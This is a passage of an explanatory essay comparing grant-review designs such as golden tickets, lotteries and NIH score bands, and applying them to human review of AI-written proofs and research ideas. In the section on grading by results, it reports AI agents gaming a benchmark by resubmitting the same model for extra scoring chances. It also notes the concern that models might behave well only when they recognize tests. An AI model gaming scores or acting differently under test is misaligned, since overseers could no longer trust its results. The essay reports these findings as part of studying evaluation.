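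The 9 may instead be mostly error. If the specialist gave B one of the 4s, the estimate falls to about 4.6. A funder that doesn't know who the specialist is should treat this as the likelier case, because less accurate reviewers produce most of the extreme scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is less than a 1% chance that the specialist gave the 9. B is probably slightly worse than A, judging by the scores alone.

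A ticket could still work, because scores don't convey how well reviewers understand a proposal. A reviewer can save her only ticket for a proposal she understands unusually well, rather than use it on one where she is guessing. This helps only if reviewers are good at telling when they know more than their colleagues.

Reviewers would rarely lack a proposal to use a ticket on. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of overrating a poor proposal, 41% of poor proposals will have at least one supporter. In four sections of a Swiss funding call, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one vote above the funding line. But a ticket can't help an idea that no reviewer supports, such as Capecchi's third project.

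Tickets might also be useful even if the lone supporter isn't right on average. If reviewers disagree most about risky projects, a funder that picks divided proposals will fund more risky work, and perhaps more of the rare large successes. Wang cites an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022) in which 605 experienced reviewers assessed mock review statements, and scores varied more for the statements that described more risk. But risky work is not always new, and the study of 49 journals did not find that reviewers disagreed more about novel papers.

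### Denmark's Villum Experiment

The Villum Foundation runs the Villum Experiment for ideas in technology and the natural sciences that will probably fail but could matter a great deal if they succeed. It made its first awards in 2017 (Aarhus University, *A study of the influence of blind peer review*). Panel members don't see applicants' names, CVs or letters of support. They score proposals independently and do not deliberate (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*). Each has one "decisive vote" to use on a proposal that seems especially promising.

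Skipping the panel meeting may help unfamiliar ideas as much as the vote does. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the novelty penalty appeared only after the panels had met. Wang also cites Carpenter and colleagues (2015), who found that discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line, more often below it than above it.

However, reviewers who work alone can't tell whether their favourite proposal needs their overruling vote. Some will use it on a proposal that would have won anyway because everyone else loves it too. The Volkswagen Foundation avoided this by having jurors play their "jokers" in a meeting, on projects the jury could not agree about.

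A decisive vote also doesn't quite guarantee funding. In an early description by the Villum Foundation, each reviewer could flag one idea, and the board needed strong arguments to reject it. In another description, the foundation promises such proposals the board's highest priority. Under the 2025 rules, the foundation ranked proposals by score, "taking the decisive votes into account", checked that the top applicants had the necessary expertise, and sent a list to the board.

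By 2025 the program was so popular that the foundation added a lottery before the review. Researchers submitted 1,207 expressions of interest for 350 places. The foundation ran the titles through a hash function, which turns text into a practically unpredictable number, and kept the 350 with the smallest numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the lottery eliminated 71% of the ideas before any reviewer could champion them.

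Bloch, Utoft and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed grantees for *Risk-taking and research funding*. According to Wang, the study is about how grantees perceive risk, so it cannot show whether decisive votes picked better projects. In another study, described by Aarhus University, researchers interviewed 24 grantees to examine whether the grants make room for risky, novel research. Science|Business reports that Andreas Kjær Stage and Ea Høg Utoft, who studied grantees' experiences, think small grants awarded for ideas rather than CVs may lead to better results and greater job satisfaction.

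These studies draw on winners, whose experience reflects the whole scheme. A grantee may have felt free to take a risk because the grant was small, the review anonymous or the rules loose. The foundation knows who cast the votes and how each proposal would have ranked without them, so it could isolate the votes' effect by comparing the proposals that won only because of a vote with the runners-up they displaced. Even then, as Wang warns, proposals with a champion may differ in other ways from those without one.

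### Plans at the National Science Foundation

The technology directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) described its own golden ticket in 2023. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published in April, NSF asks for money for a new Metascience Unit, which would test golden tickets as a way "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". Zhang (2026) reported that the same request would cut the agency's funding by 54%.

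That summer a White House report recommended golden tickets for federal agencies. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reported in *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* that NSF's technology directorate was already piloting them. In August NSF confirmed that it was piloting ways to find unconventional proposals that consensus panels might not advance, but it did not mention golden tickets. In September NSF announced that its new Office of Metascience would assess new initiatives and end the ones that don't work. No results from the pilot appear to be public, and Wang notes that the proposal for wider trials came without an evaluation of outcomes.

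The budget cut would let tickets decide a larger share of the grants, because the number of tickets depends on the number of reviewers, not on the number of grants. Ten reviewers with one ticket each could decide up to half of 20 grants. If the budget shrank to ten grants, they could decide all ten, and the panel's ranking would no longer matter. To avoid this, a funder with little money would have to give tickets to only some of its reviewers.

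### Tickets against the runners-up

A funder with money for a few extra grants could use golden tickets to award them, or it could continue down the ranking and fund the proposals that narrowly missed. Wang (September 2026) asked which approach would pick better work, using papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. The conference publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Rejected papers usually appear elsewhere, so it is possible to see how they did. Funders can rarely do this with rejected grant proposals.

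The main sample has 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024 (leaving out 2020, when the scoring scale was unusual). Wang imagined that the conference had extra places equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the papers it accepted each year, and filled them from the rejected papers in five ways:

- by highest average score
- by highest single score
- by variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread
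- by lone support, meaning the gap between the highest score and the second highest, after removing the part that the average and the number of reviewers could predict
- by lottery

Ranking proposals by variance treats a lone critic like a lone supporter, while a golden ticket takes only the supporter into account. Proposal B, with one 9 and four 4s, has a variance of 4 and a gap of 5 between its top two scores. A proposal with four 6s and a single 1 has the same average and variance, but no gap between its top two scores.

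The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over a lottery, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first two results columns use citations over two years, and the last uses citations over three years and includes only papers up to 2022.

| Rule | 1% extra places | 10% extra places | 10%, three years of citations |
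|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +10.7 (2.7 to 16.0) | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) | +11.1 (7.9 to 14.1) |
| Highest score | +9.2 (2.1 to 16.3) | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) | +9.0 (6.4 to 13.3) |
| Variance | +0.7 (−6.3 to 8.9) | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) | +3.6 (0.5 to 7.1) |
| Lone support | +3.8 (−6.6 to 10.4) | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) | −1.1 (−4.8 to 1.9) |

With 10% extra places, the average score outperformed lone support by 7.75 percentile points (4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as the lottery, to within 5 points either way. The test would not have shown this equivalence with a stricter margin of 3 points, and it did not show equivalence at 5 points with 5% extra places. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

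Wang also paired papers that had the same year, number of reviewers and average score, but where only one of the two had any score good enough for acceptance. If a supporter knows something that the average doesn't reflect, the paper with the supporter should do better. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was only 0.17 points (−2.60 to 2.76).

Lone support is a harsh stand-in for a real ticket, though, because it largely ignores the average. It can favour a paper that scored 7, 2, 2 and 2 about as much as one that scored 9, 4, 4 and 4. A reviewer with one ticket would presumably use it on her favourite paper, which is closer to ranking papers by their highest score. Ranking that way did nearly as well as ranking by the average. Its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average, so it probably worked because papers with one very high score tend to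 have good averages too. Real tickets might therefore choose decent work, but no better than the runners-up.

Wang could not tell whether a lone 9 came from a reviewer who gives every paper a 9, because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. Real tickets would also solve this problem, because if each reviewer has only one, a generous reviewer has no more influence than a strict one.

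The evidence on disagreement in general is mixed. Variance beat lone support by 3 points (0.5 to 6.0), but the comparison is uneven because Wang had removed the effect of the average score from lone support and not from variance. Variance clearly beat the lottery in only one of the seven years. Xie and colleagues (2024) studied the same conference and found that papers with more inconsistent reviews received more citations, even among rejected papers. Barnett and colleagues found no such link in their sample of funded grants.

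Wang could not verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers, nearly all of them from 2022 or later. When the sample stops at 2022, 86% of papers have a record, and the average's lead over lone support grows to 11 points. Missing data are therefore unlikely to have created the result. But the result could still be wrong if the missing papers were the ones that lone supporters had been right about, and the data can't rule this out.

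A larger weakness is that average citations barely reflect rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for having tickets. With 10% extra places, lone support selected 455 papers with known citations. If ten of them had been breakthroughs at the top of the citation ranking instead of papers at the 50th percentile, the group's average would have been only 1.1 percentile points higher, too little to notice.

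The study also concerns finished papers, which can go to another conference if rejected, whereas an unfunded project may never happen. No reviewer in the study used a golden ticket. The study does provide a fair standard for future trials. A funder testing golden tickets should compare them with funding the runners-up, not only with ordinary rejection or a lottery.

NIH used money from the 2009 Recovery Act to fund proposals that had missed its usual cutoff, and these 165 grants did about as well per dollar as those that had met it. Wang adds that the 165 ran for less time and had smaller budgets. This may have raised their results per dollar, because doubling a laboratory's money does not usually double its citations. The comparison also showed no clear difference between the two groups, which is weaker evidence than showing that they were equal.

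### How scientists would weigh a divided panel

A funder could also keep the average but give a small bonus to proposals that divide the reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would want this. They asked active biomedical researchers who had won NIH funding to rank projects for funding, four at a time. For each project, the researchers saw a real abstract without names, 30 invented reviewer scores, and the average and spread of those scores. Because the scores were random, the projects themselves could not explain any preference for a certain pattern of scores.

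NIH's method counts only the average score, but the scientists accepted an average 0.1 points lower in return for a variance 1 point higher. Proposal B has a variance of 4, so to them it would be worth as much as a proposal that every reviewer scored 5.4. That puts it ahead of A but still below a funding line of 6. A bonus of this size can get a proposal that divides reviewers funded only if its average is already close to the line.

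The scientists also favored a few very high scores more than the variance alone would explain, which gives some support to the idea behind golden tickets. They showed no extra preference for panels split into two camps. Unlike reviewers in earlier studies, they did not give bad reviews more weight than good ones. Carson and colleagues conclude that a funder could support riskier work by considering the spread of all the scores, without giving anyone a veto or a golden ticket.

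Participants were more tolerant of disagreement when the projects were close to their own field. This is surprising, because experts tend to score proposals in their own area more harshly. Perhaps experts who can judge the abstract for themselves worry less about a hostile reviewer.

In a second experiment, scientists chose a set of projects to fund and then learned that their budget had changed. They tended to cut projects that had divided reviewers when the budget shrank, but did not add many such projects when it grew. So a temporary budget cut might leave a funder with a more cautious set of projects even after the money came back.

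Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of real and experimental scores. On average, the full sample's preferences changed 5% of funding decisions, and those of scientists closest to the field changed 10%. Across all of NIH, a 10% change would affect billions of dollars a year.

None of this shows that the scientists were right, because they were stating preferences about projects with made-up scores, and no outcome could prove them wrong. They also saw 30 scores per project, while many funders collect three. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in a variance estimated from 30 scores is about a quarter of the variance. With three scores, the error is as large as the variance itself, so a bonus for disagreement among three reviewers would mostly reward luck.

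An experiment with real money would be better. In 2023 Carson and colleagues noted that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. NIH could learn a lot from its own files, but it had refused to give researchers individual reviewers' scores.

### NIH's plan to withhold exact scores

In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* proposed reporting the results of peer review in three bands. Panel members would score applications as they do now, but NIH would use the average scores only to sort applications into the bands. The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". Applicants, their institutions, and even NIH's own program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would learn an application's band but not its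 average score or percentile. They would still receive the written critiques, the assigned reviewers' scores on each criterion and a summary of any discussion.

NIH argues that scores separate applications imperfectly and that its institutes have relied on them too much. Without exact scores, staff would have to read the critiques and weigh them against the institute's priorities. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) explains that the bands are wide so that they don't become new funding lines. It also says the change would bring NIH closer to the practice of other federal agencies, including NSF.

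The research on scores partly supports NIH. Fang and colleagues' results imply that a difference of one or two percentile points among the best applications means almost nothing. But a group containing a quarter of all applications covers a wide range. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that scores may still convey an important difference between the top and bottom of a group, and AIBS (2026) argues that "imperfect information is far more useful than none". Li and Agha's results suggest that scores do convey such a difference when the gap is ten percentile points or more.

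The bands would leave staff with a great deal to decide. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate for fiscal 2025 at about 13%. At that rate, staff would choose about half the applications in the top band if every grant went there, or about one in four if they used both bands. The panel would screen applications as it would for a partial lottery, but staff would make the final choice instead of chance.

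Bands would protect a new idea only if the reviewers' penalty didn't push it into a lower band. An application marked down from the 8th percentile to the 20th would look the same to staff as the best one in the round, but one marked down from the 20th to the 30th would drop into the lower band. Staff also couldn't tell from the bands whether the panel was divided, because proposals A and B would land in the same one.

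NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends temporary rules that the agency introduced to clear a backlog after the 2025 government shutdown. Panels discuss only 30–35% of applications, but staff may also fund applications in the middle third, which the panel calls "competitive but not discussed". Discussed applications still get a score, and their summaries include a sentence on how far the panel agreed. A program officer could use that sentence to start looking for other proposals like proposal B.

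Many of the objections concern accountability. The Society for Neuroscience argues that without scores, neither Congress nor the public could easily tell when NIH had departed from the panel's judgment. This matters more now that political appointees review grants. The society also complains that NIH has not published the evidence behind the plan or named the people who drew it up. Marcum (2026) predicts in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that staff would build their own undocumented rankings from the critiques. He also points out that applicants in the second band could not tell whether their proposal was a near miss or needed a complete redesign.

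DrugMonkey suspects that NIH already chose its 2026 grants in much this way. He is one reviewer judging from which of one panel's applications were funded, and he did not know the final scores. He also warns that if staff choose by reading critiques, reviewers who want a proposal funded will write whatever they think staff want to read, and the critiques will become less honest.

Funders can discourage staff from reading too much into a score without hiding it. The Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) recommends reporting how uncertain each score is, trying partial lotteries, and testing any change on a small scale first. If uncertainty were reported, staff might learn that an application was at the 15th percentile but could easily have been anywhere from the 5th to the 30th. Marcum would go further and publish the scores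 of every application, funded or not, which would also help researchers study what panels reject.

If NIH adopts the bands, it could turn them into a useful experiment by storing the exact scores and releasing them to researchers years later. Staff would have chosen applications without knowing the exact scores, so researchers could compare the staff's choices with the top-ranked applications. The comment period closed on October 13, and in early November the plan was still a proposal.

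## What these designs suggest for human review of AI outputs

Grant reviewers have to predict whether a project will work, because nobody can be sure until someone carries it out. People who review AI outputs sometimes have an easier job. They can check a finished proof, for example, regardless of what they expected. But when they review a research plan, they are in much the same position as a grant panel, and some of the remedies for conservative panels may carry over.

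### Checking a proof instead of judging it

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The best possible method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^ω arithmetic operations, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the history. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known method had reached 2.371. No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected ω to be 2.

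The AI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations, compared with a hundred million if ω were 2.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. He doubted them only because he saw no strong argument either way. He had also expected that proving ω was above 2 would be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in his field. A proposal to attempt such a proof would probably have scored badly with a funding panel in 2025.

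An AI proof in geometry overturned a similar expectation. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement of points has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid does. OpenAI says this was widely believed for decades. Its model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014.

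Nobody has to weigh these expectations against the matrix proof, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms. The program does not penalize novelty and makes practically no errors. In a report on another OpenAI result, Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of all 257,771 lines, which two separately written checkers accepted.

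People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. Maier read the file that contains the statement and found it short and clear. The formal version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Reviewers therefore have to judge a few definitions instead of a 111-page argument, though a mistake in those definitions would make the check worthless.

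Results without a formal version need the usual caution. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

Knowing that a proof is correct is also different from understanding it, and Aaronson thinks that understanding may take years. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that an AI proof in his specialty is correct, since it has a Lean version, but he found the reasoning OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque". Human experts have started working to understand the matrix result. Several re-proved the half that OpenAI had published in October, that ω is at most 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it to other researchers.

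A checker also can't identify which results matter. Go Check Yourself cites a New Scientist report in which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams point out that the matrix paper contains a second major result. One section implies that any circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list does, which researchers had long been unable to prove. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this result. When AI systems produce more correct proofs than people can read, someone has to choose which to read first, and that choice could again favor familiar work.

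### Grading by expert opinion or by results

Research plans have no formal check, so an evaluator can either ask experts to judge them or carry them out and measure the results. Researchers tried both in 2026.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to assess 135 proposals, all written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

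Before discussion, researchers in different discussion pairs preferred the same one of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Afterward they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion didn't bring separate groups closer overall, as with the mock NIH panels. But for judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues built their test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The other models were close to chance, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

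Experts may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones despite the 53%, because AI graders had already discarded the weaker proposals in several rounds. The researchers were comparing those that remained, like the reviewers in the Wisconsin experiment. They also worked fast. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Based on transcripts, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the text, 23% to different expectations about matters of fact (such as how well a technique would generalize), and 21% to weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

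More time would reduce the misreadings, but the test would still measure only agreement with the researchers. A model that matched all 92 labels would repeat any novelty penalty that the researchers share and still get a perfect score.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) grades contestants by their results instead. Its eight machine-learning tasks include choosing training data for a language model. Each contestant, an AI model or one of 24 human experts, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code, using up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The final score comes from test data that the contestant never sees.

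Contestants were compared by how much computing time each needed to reach a certain score. If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also judged ideas by their results. They gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents invented training methods, tried them on small models and measured the change in scores on public tests. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average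 of 6.4 hours of trying.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the AI score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement error, the best would look about 2.6 standard errors better than it really was. On a safety test that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults, which is firmer evidence.

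Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but on the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report a separate figure, its multiplier was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85), about level with the best expert. This suggests that a model can get results without sharing experts' opinions, though it doesn't prove the TASTE researchers wrong, because TASTE covers safety proposals and TasteVal covers machine-learning experiments. A reviewer who accepted only models that agree with experts would have rejected Claude Opus 5.

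Grading by results has weaknesses too. It needs a score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on those four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Scoring also gives agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a higher score.

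The results so far also involve little that is new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the existing literature. None of these submissions, and none of the human experts' submissions, contained a component that the literature lacked. TasteVal therefore gives no example of a strange idea that turned out to be right, although its scoring would not have penalized one.

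*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a third grading method. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by AI models from the literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on concrete approaches. Of the three methods, this one penalizes new ideas the most, because a sound proposal counts as a miss if nobody else pursued it.

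### Drawing lots for what to test

AI systems can write research ideas much faster than anyone can test them. A laboratory could remove the unsound ideas and pick at random from the rest, as in a partial lottery. No study seems to have compared random selection with expert choice for AI-written ideas, so the case for random selection is an inference from grants and from the agreement figures in TASTE.

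If two experts agree only 53% of the time, letting one of them choose is already close to a coin toss, so a random draw would probably do little worse. When an expert is confident and sees a gap of two points or more, other experts agree about four times in five, so the filter should act on those judgments.

As with grants, a lottery would help new work only if enough of it got past the filter. The filters in the automated-researcher study should let it through, because they don't depend on whether an idea sounds plausible. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, or if its code broke a rule, for instance by training on the test questions.

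A lottery may promote novelty less among AI outputs than among human applicants, because the outputs are so alike. In the sycophancy task, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, so a random draw of ten would have only an 18% chance of including any other. Sorting the methods by approach and drawing from each group would ensure that the rarer approaches are included.

Chen and colleagues tried a more direct approach in two extra runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, in which an AI judge rejected any method it rated as too familiar. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. On the tests the agents were optimizing, the novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse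 on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to show whether requiring novelty is worthwhile, but they give no reason to treat an unfamiliar method as a bad one.

A laboratory could use forecasts to set the odds in the draw, giving ideas with better forecasts a better chance without shutting out the others. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The newest models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score will be the same as last time) and the best that random variation allows. The laboratory would need to check whether the forecasts are less accurate for unusual experiments, which seems likely.

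None of this is worthwhile when tests are quick and need little equipment. Each method in the automated-researcher study took about half an hour to test on one chip, so the agents could test everything that passed the filters. Lotteries are useful when a test takes weeks or uses scarce equipment.

### A vote that buys a test

A reviewer of AI outputs could have a golden ticket too, though this is also untested. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Wang found that rejected papers with only one strong supporter did no better than rejected papers chosen at random.

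TASTE gives a little support to one assumption behind tickets, that reviewers can tell when their own judgment is reliable. After discussion, judgments made with strong confidence matched those of outside researchers 68% of the time, compared with 42% for medium confidence and 46% for weak. But a ticket is meant for cases where every other reviewer disagrees, and agreement rates can't show who is right in those cases.

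AI reviewers would need extra precautions. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, the probability it gave that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. A single high score may therefore mean only that the proposal came first. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things, and averaging their scores would not correct for that.

A reviewer's golden ticket should probably only allow an AI system's plan to be tested. A funder whose reviewer backs the wrong proposal loses one grant, but the loss might have no such limit if a single reviewer could put an AI system's plan into effect.

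### Freedom earned by track record

The equivalent of a person-based grant would be letting an AI system with a good record choose its own work. Chen and colleagues tested part of this. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets worked on the same seven faults and did about equally well.

The study detected no benefit from human direction on these problems. But the guided agents were free to drop the human's idea after a fair try, and every agent had read a survey of the same literature, which people had mostly written. The agents were also not given their freedom because of a past record, so the experiment does not show whether such a record is a good basis for granting it.

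Aaronson already bases trust on track record. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly backed up their proofs with Lean, he now presumes that any proof from either company is correct unless he learns otherwise. The three withdrawn manuscripts show that a record built on formally checked proofs is a less reliable guide to unchecked ones. They came from the same company and the same collection, and lacked only the formal check.

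A good record on one kind of task may be weak evidence of ability on another. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A laboratory that let a model set its research agenda because the model designs excellent studies would be relying on the wrong evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a similar gap within a single job. The strongest human contestants measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, which did well overall, rarely repeated an experiment.

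There are two more reasons for doubt, both inferences. A scientist remains the same person throughout a seven-year appointment, but an AI company may replace its model several times a year, and the track record is then that of an earlier model. Also, Manso's argument for tolerating early failure assumes that the scientist wants to keep her funding. An AI system may have no such incentive, so tolerating its early failures might not change its behavior unless its training or instructions reward exploration.

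### What a mistake costs

Suppose an output brings a gain B if it is right and a loss C if it is wrong. If the chance that it is right is p, trying it yields pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is positive when

p > C/(B + C).

A failed grant costs at most about its budget, and a success can be worth many times that. If a success gains B = 10 and a failure loses C = 1, a project is worth funding when its chance of success is above 9%. A wrong action by an AI system, such as a faulty change to software that a hospital depends on, may do far more harm than the right action does good. If C is 1,000 and B is still 10, the chance of being right must be above 99%. The remedies for conservative panels all involve approving more long shots, which is sensible when the threshold is 9% but would be reckless for AI actions that need a 99% chance of being right.

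The threshold also determines how long a track record must be. After n successes and no failures, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n), if the next task is of the same kind. The table keeps B at 10. Its last column assumes a check that catches 99% of wrong outputs before they do harm and lets every correct one through, which in effect divides C by 100.

| Loss if wrong | Chance of being right needed | Successes in a row needed to show it | Chance needed with the check |
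|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 91% | 32 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 302 | 50% |

Two successes are enough to justify a low-stakes gamble, while the most dangerous kind of action needs about 300. A good check helps more than a long record because it lowers the highest required chance of success from 99% to 50%. A formal proof check catches practically every error and lowers it almost to zero, so a mathematician can let an AI system attempt any proof, however unlikely it is to succeed.

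For other outputs, the loss depends on where they are used. A bad training method that an agent tests on a small model wastes half an hour of computing, but the same method in a product used by millions of people could do serious harm. A laboratory can therefore take more risks in what it tests than in what it releases.

This works only as far as the tests resemble real use. Chen and colleagues did not find out whether their improvements would survive further training on other tasks. In their work on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model better at recognizing tests, since such a model might behave well only during tests.

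The formula relies on averages, so it suits decisions that people make many times and can recover from. If a mistake would be irreversible, they can't count on later gains to make up for it. The formula is also only as reliable as p, which for an unfamiliar output is usually a reviewer's guess, already lowered by any bias against novelty. At a threshold of 99%, a reviewer who estimates p at 98% when it is really 99.5% will reject an output worth trying. When errors do this much harm, safety probably requires some false rejections, and it helps to know how many there are.

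### Auditing the rejections

Unlike most rejected grant projects, rejected AI outputs still exist, so someone can test a random sample of them. This is also a proposal based on what grant studies lacked, and the numbers here are invented.

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 outputs and reject 900. An auditor picks 60 of the 900 at random, tests them thoroughly, and finds that three are sound. This suggests that 5% of the rejected outputs are sound, or about 45 of the 900. The 95% interval is about 1% to 14%, so the true number could plausibly be from 9 to 125.

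A 5% miss rate can mean that reviewers rejected a much larger share of the sound outputs, because the rate is a share of all rejected outputs, most of which deserved rejection. If 90 of the 100 accepted outputs were sound, and about 45 of the 900 rejected ones were too, the reviewers rejected a third of the roughly 135 sound outputs. Across the interval for the miss rate, that share ranges from 9% to 58%. To estimate the miss rate to within about two percentage points, the auditor would have to test around 300 of the 900 rejected outputs.

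An audit could also look for a novelty penalty. Someone would label each output as familiar or unfamiliar before the review, and the auditor would test 30 rejected outputs of each kind. If three of the 60 proved sound and all three were unfamiliar, that would be only weak evidence of a penalty, because chance would produce this result about one time in eight.

The auditor has to use results or a formal check, because a second group of reviewers with the same prejudice would reject the same outputs, and the auditor would conclude that nothing was wrong.

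The test must also be strict. If it wrongly passes 5% of unsound outputs, an average of three in 60 will pass, which is the number the auditor found. Testing those three again would remove most of the doubt, since an unsound output would pass two independent tests only once in 400 tries.
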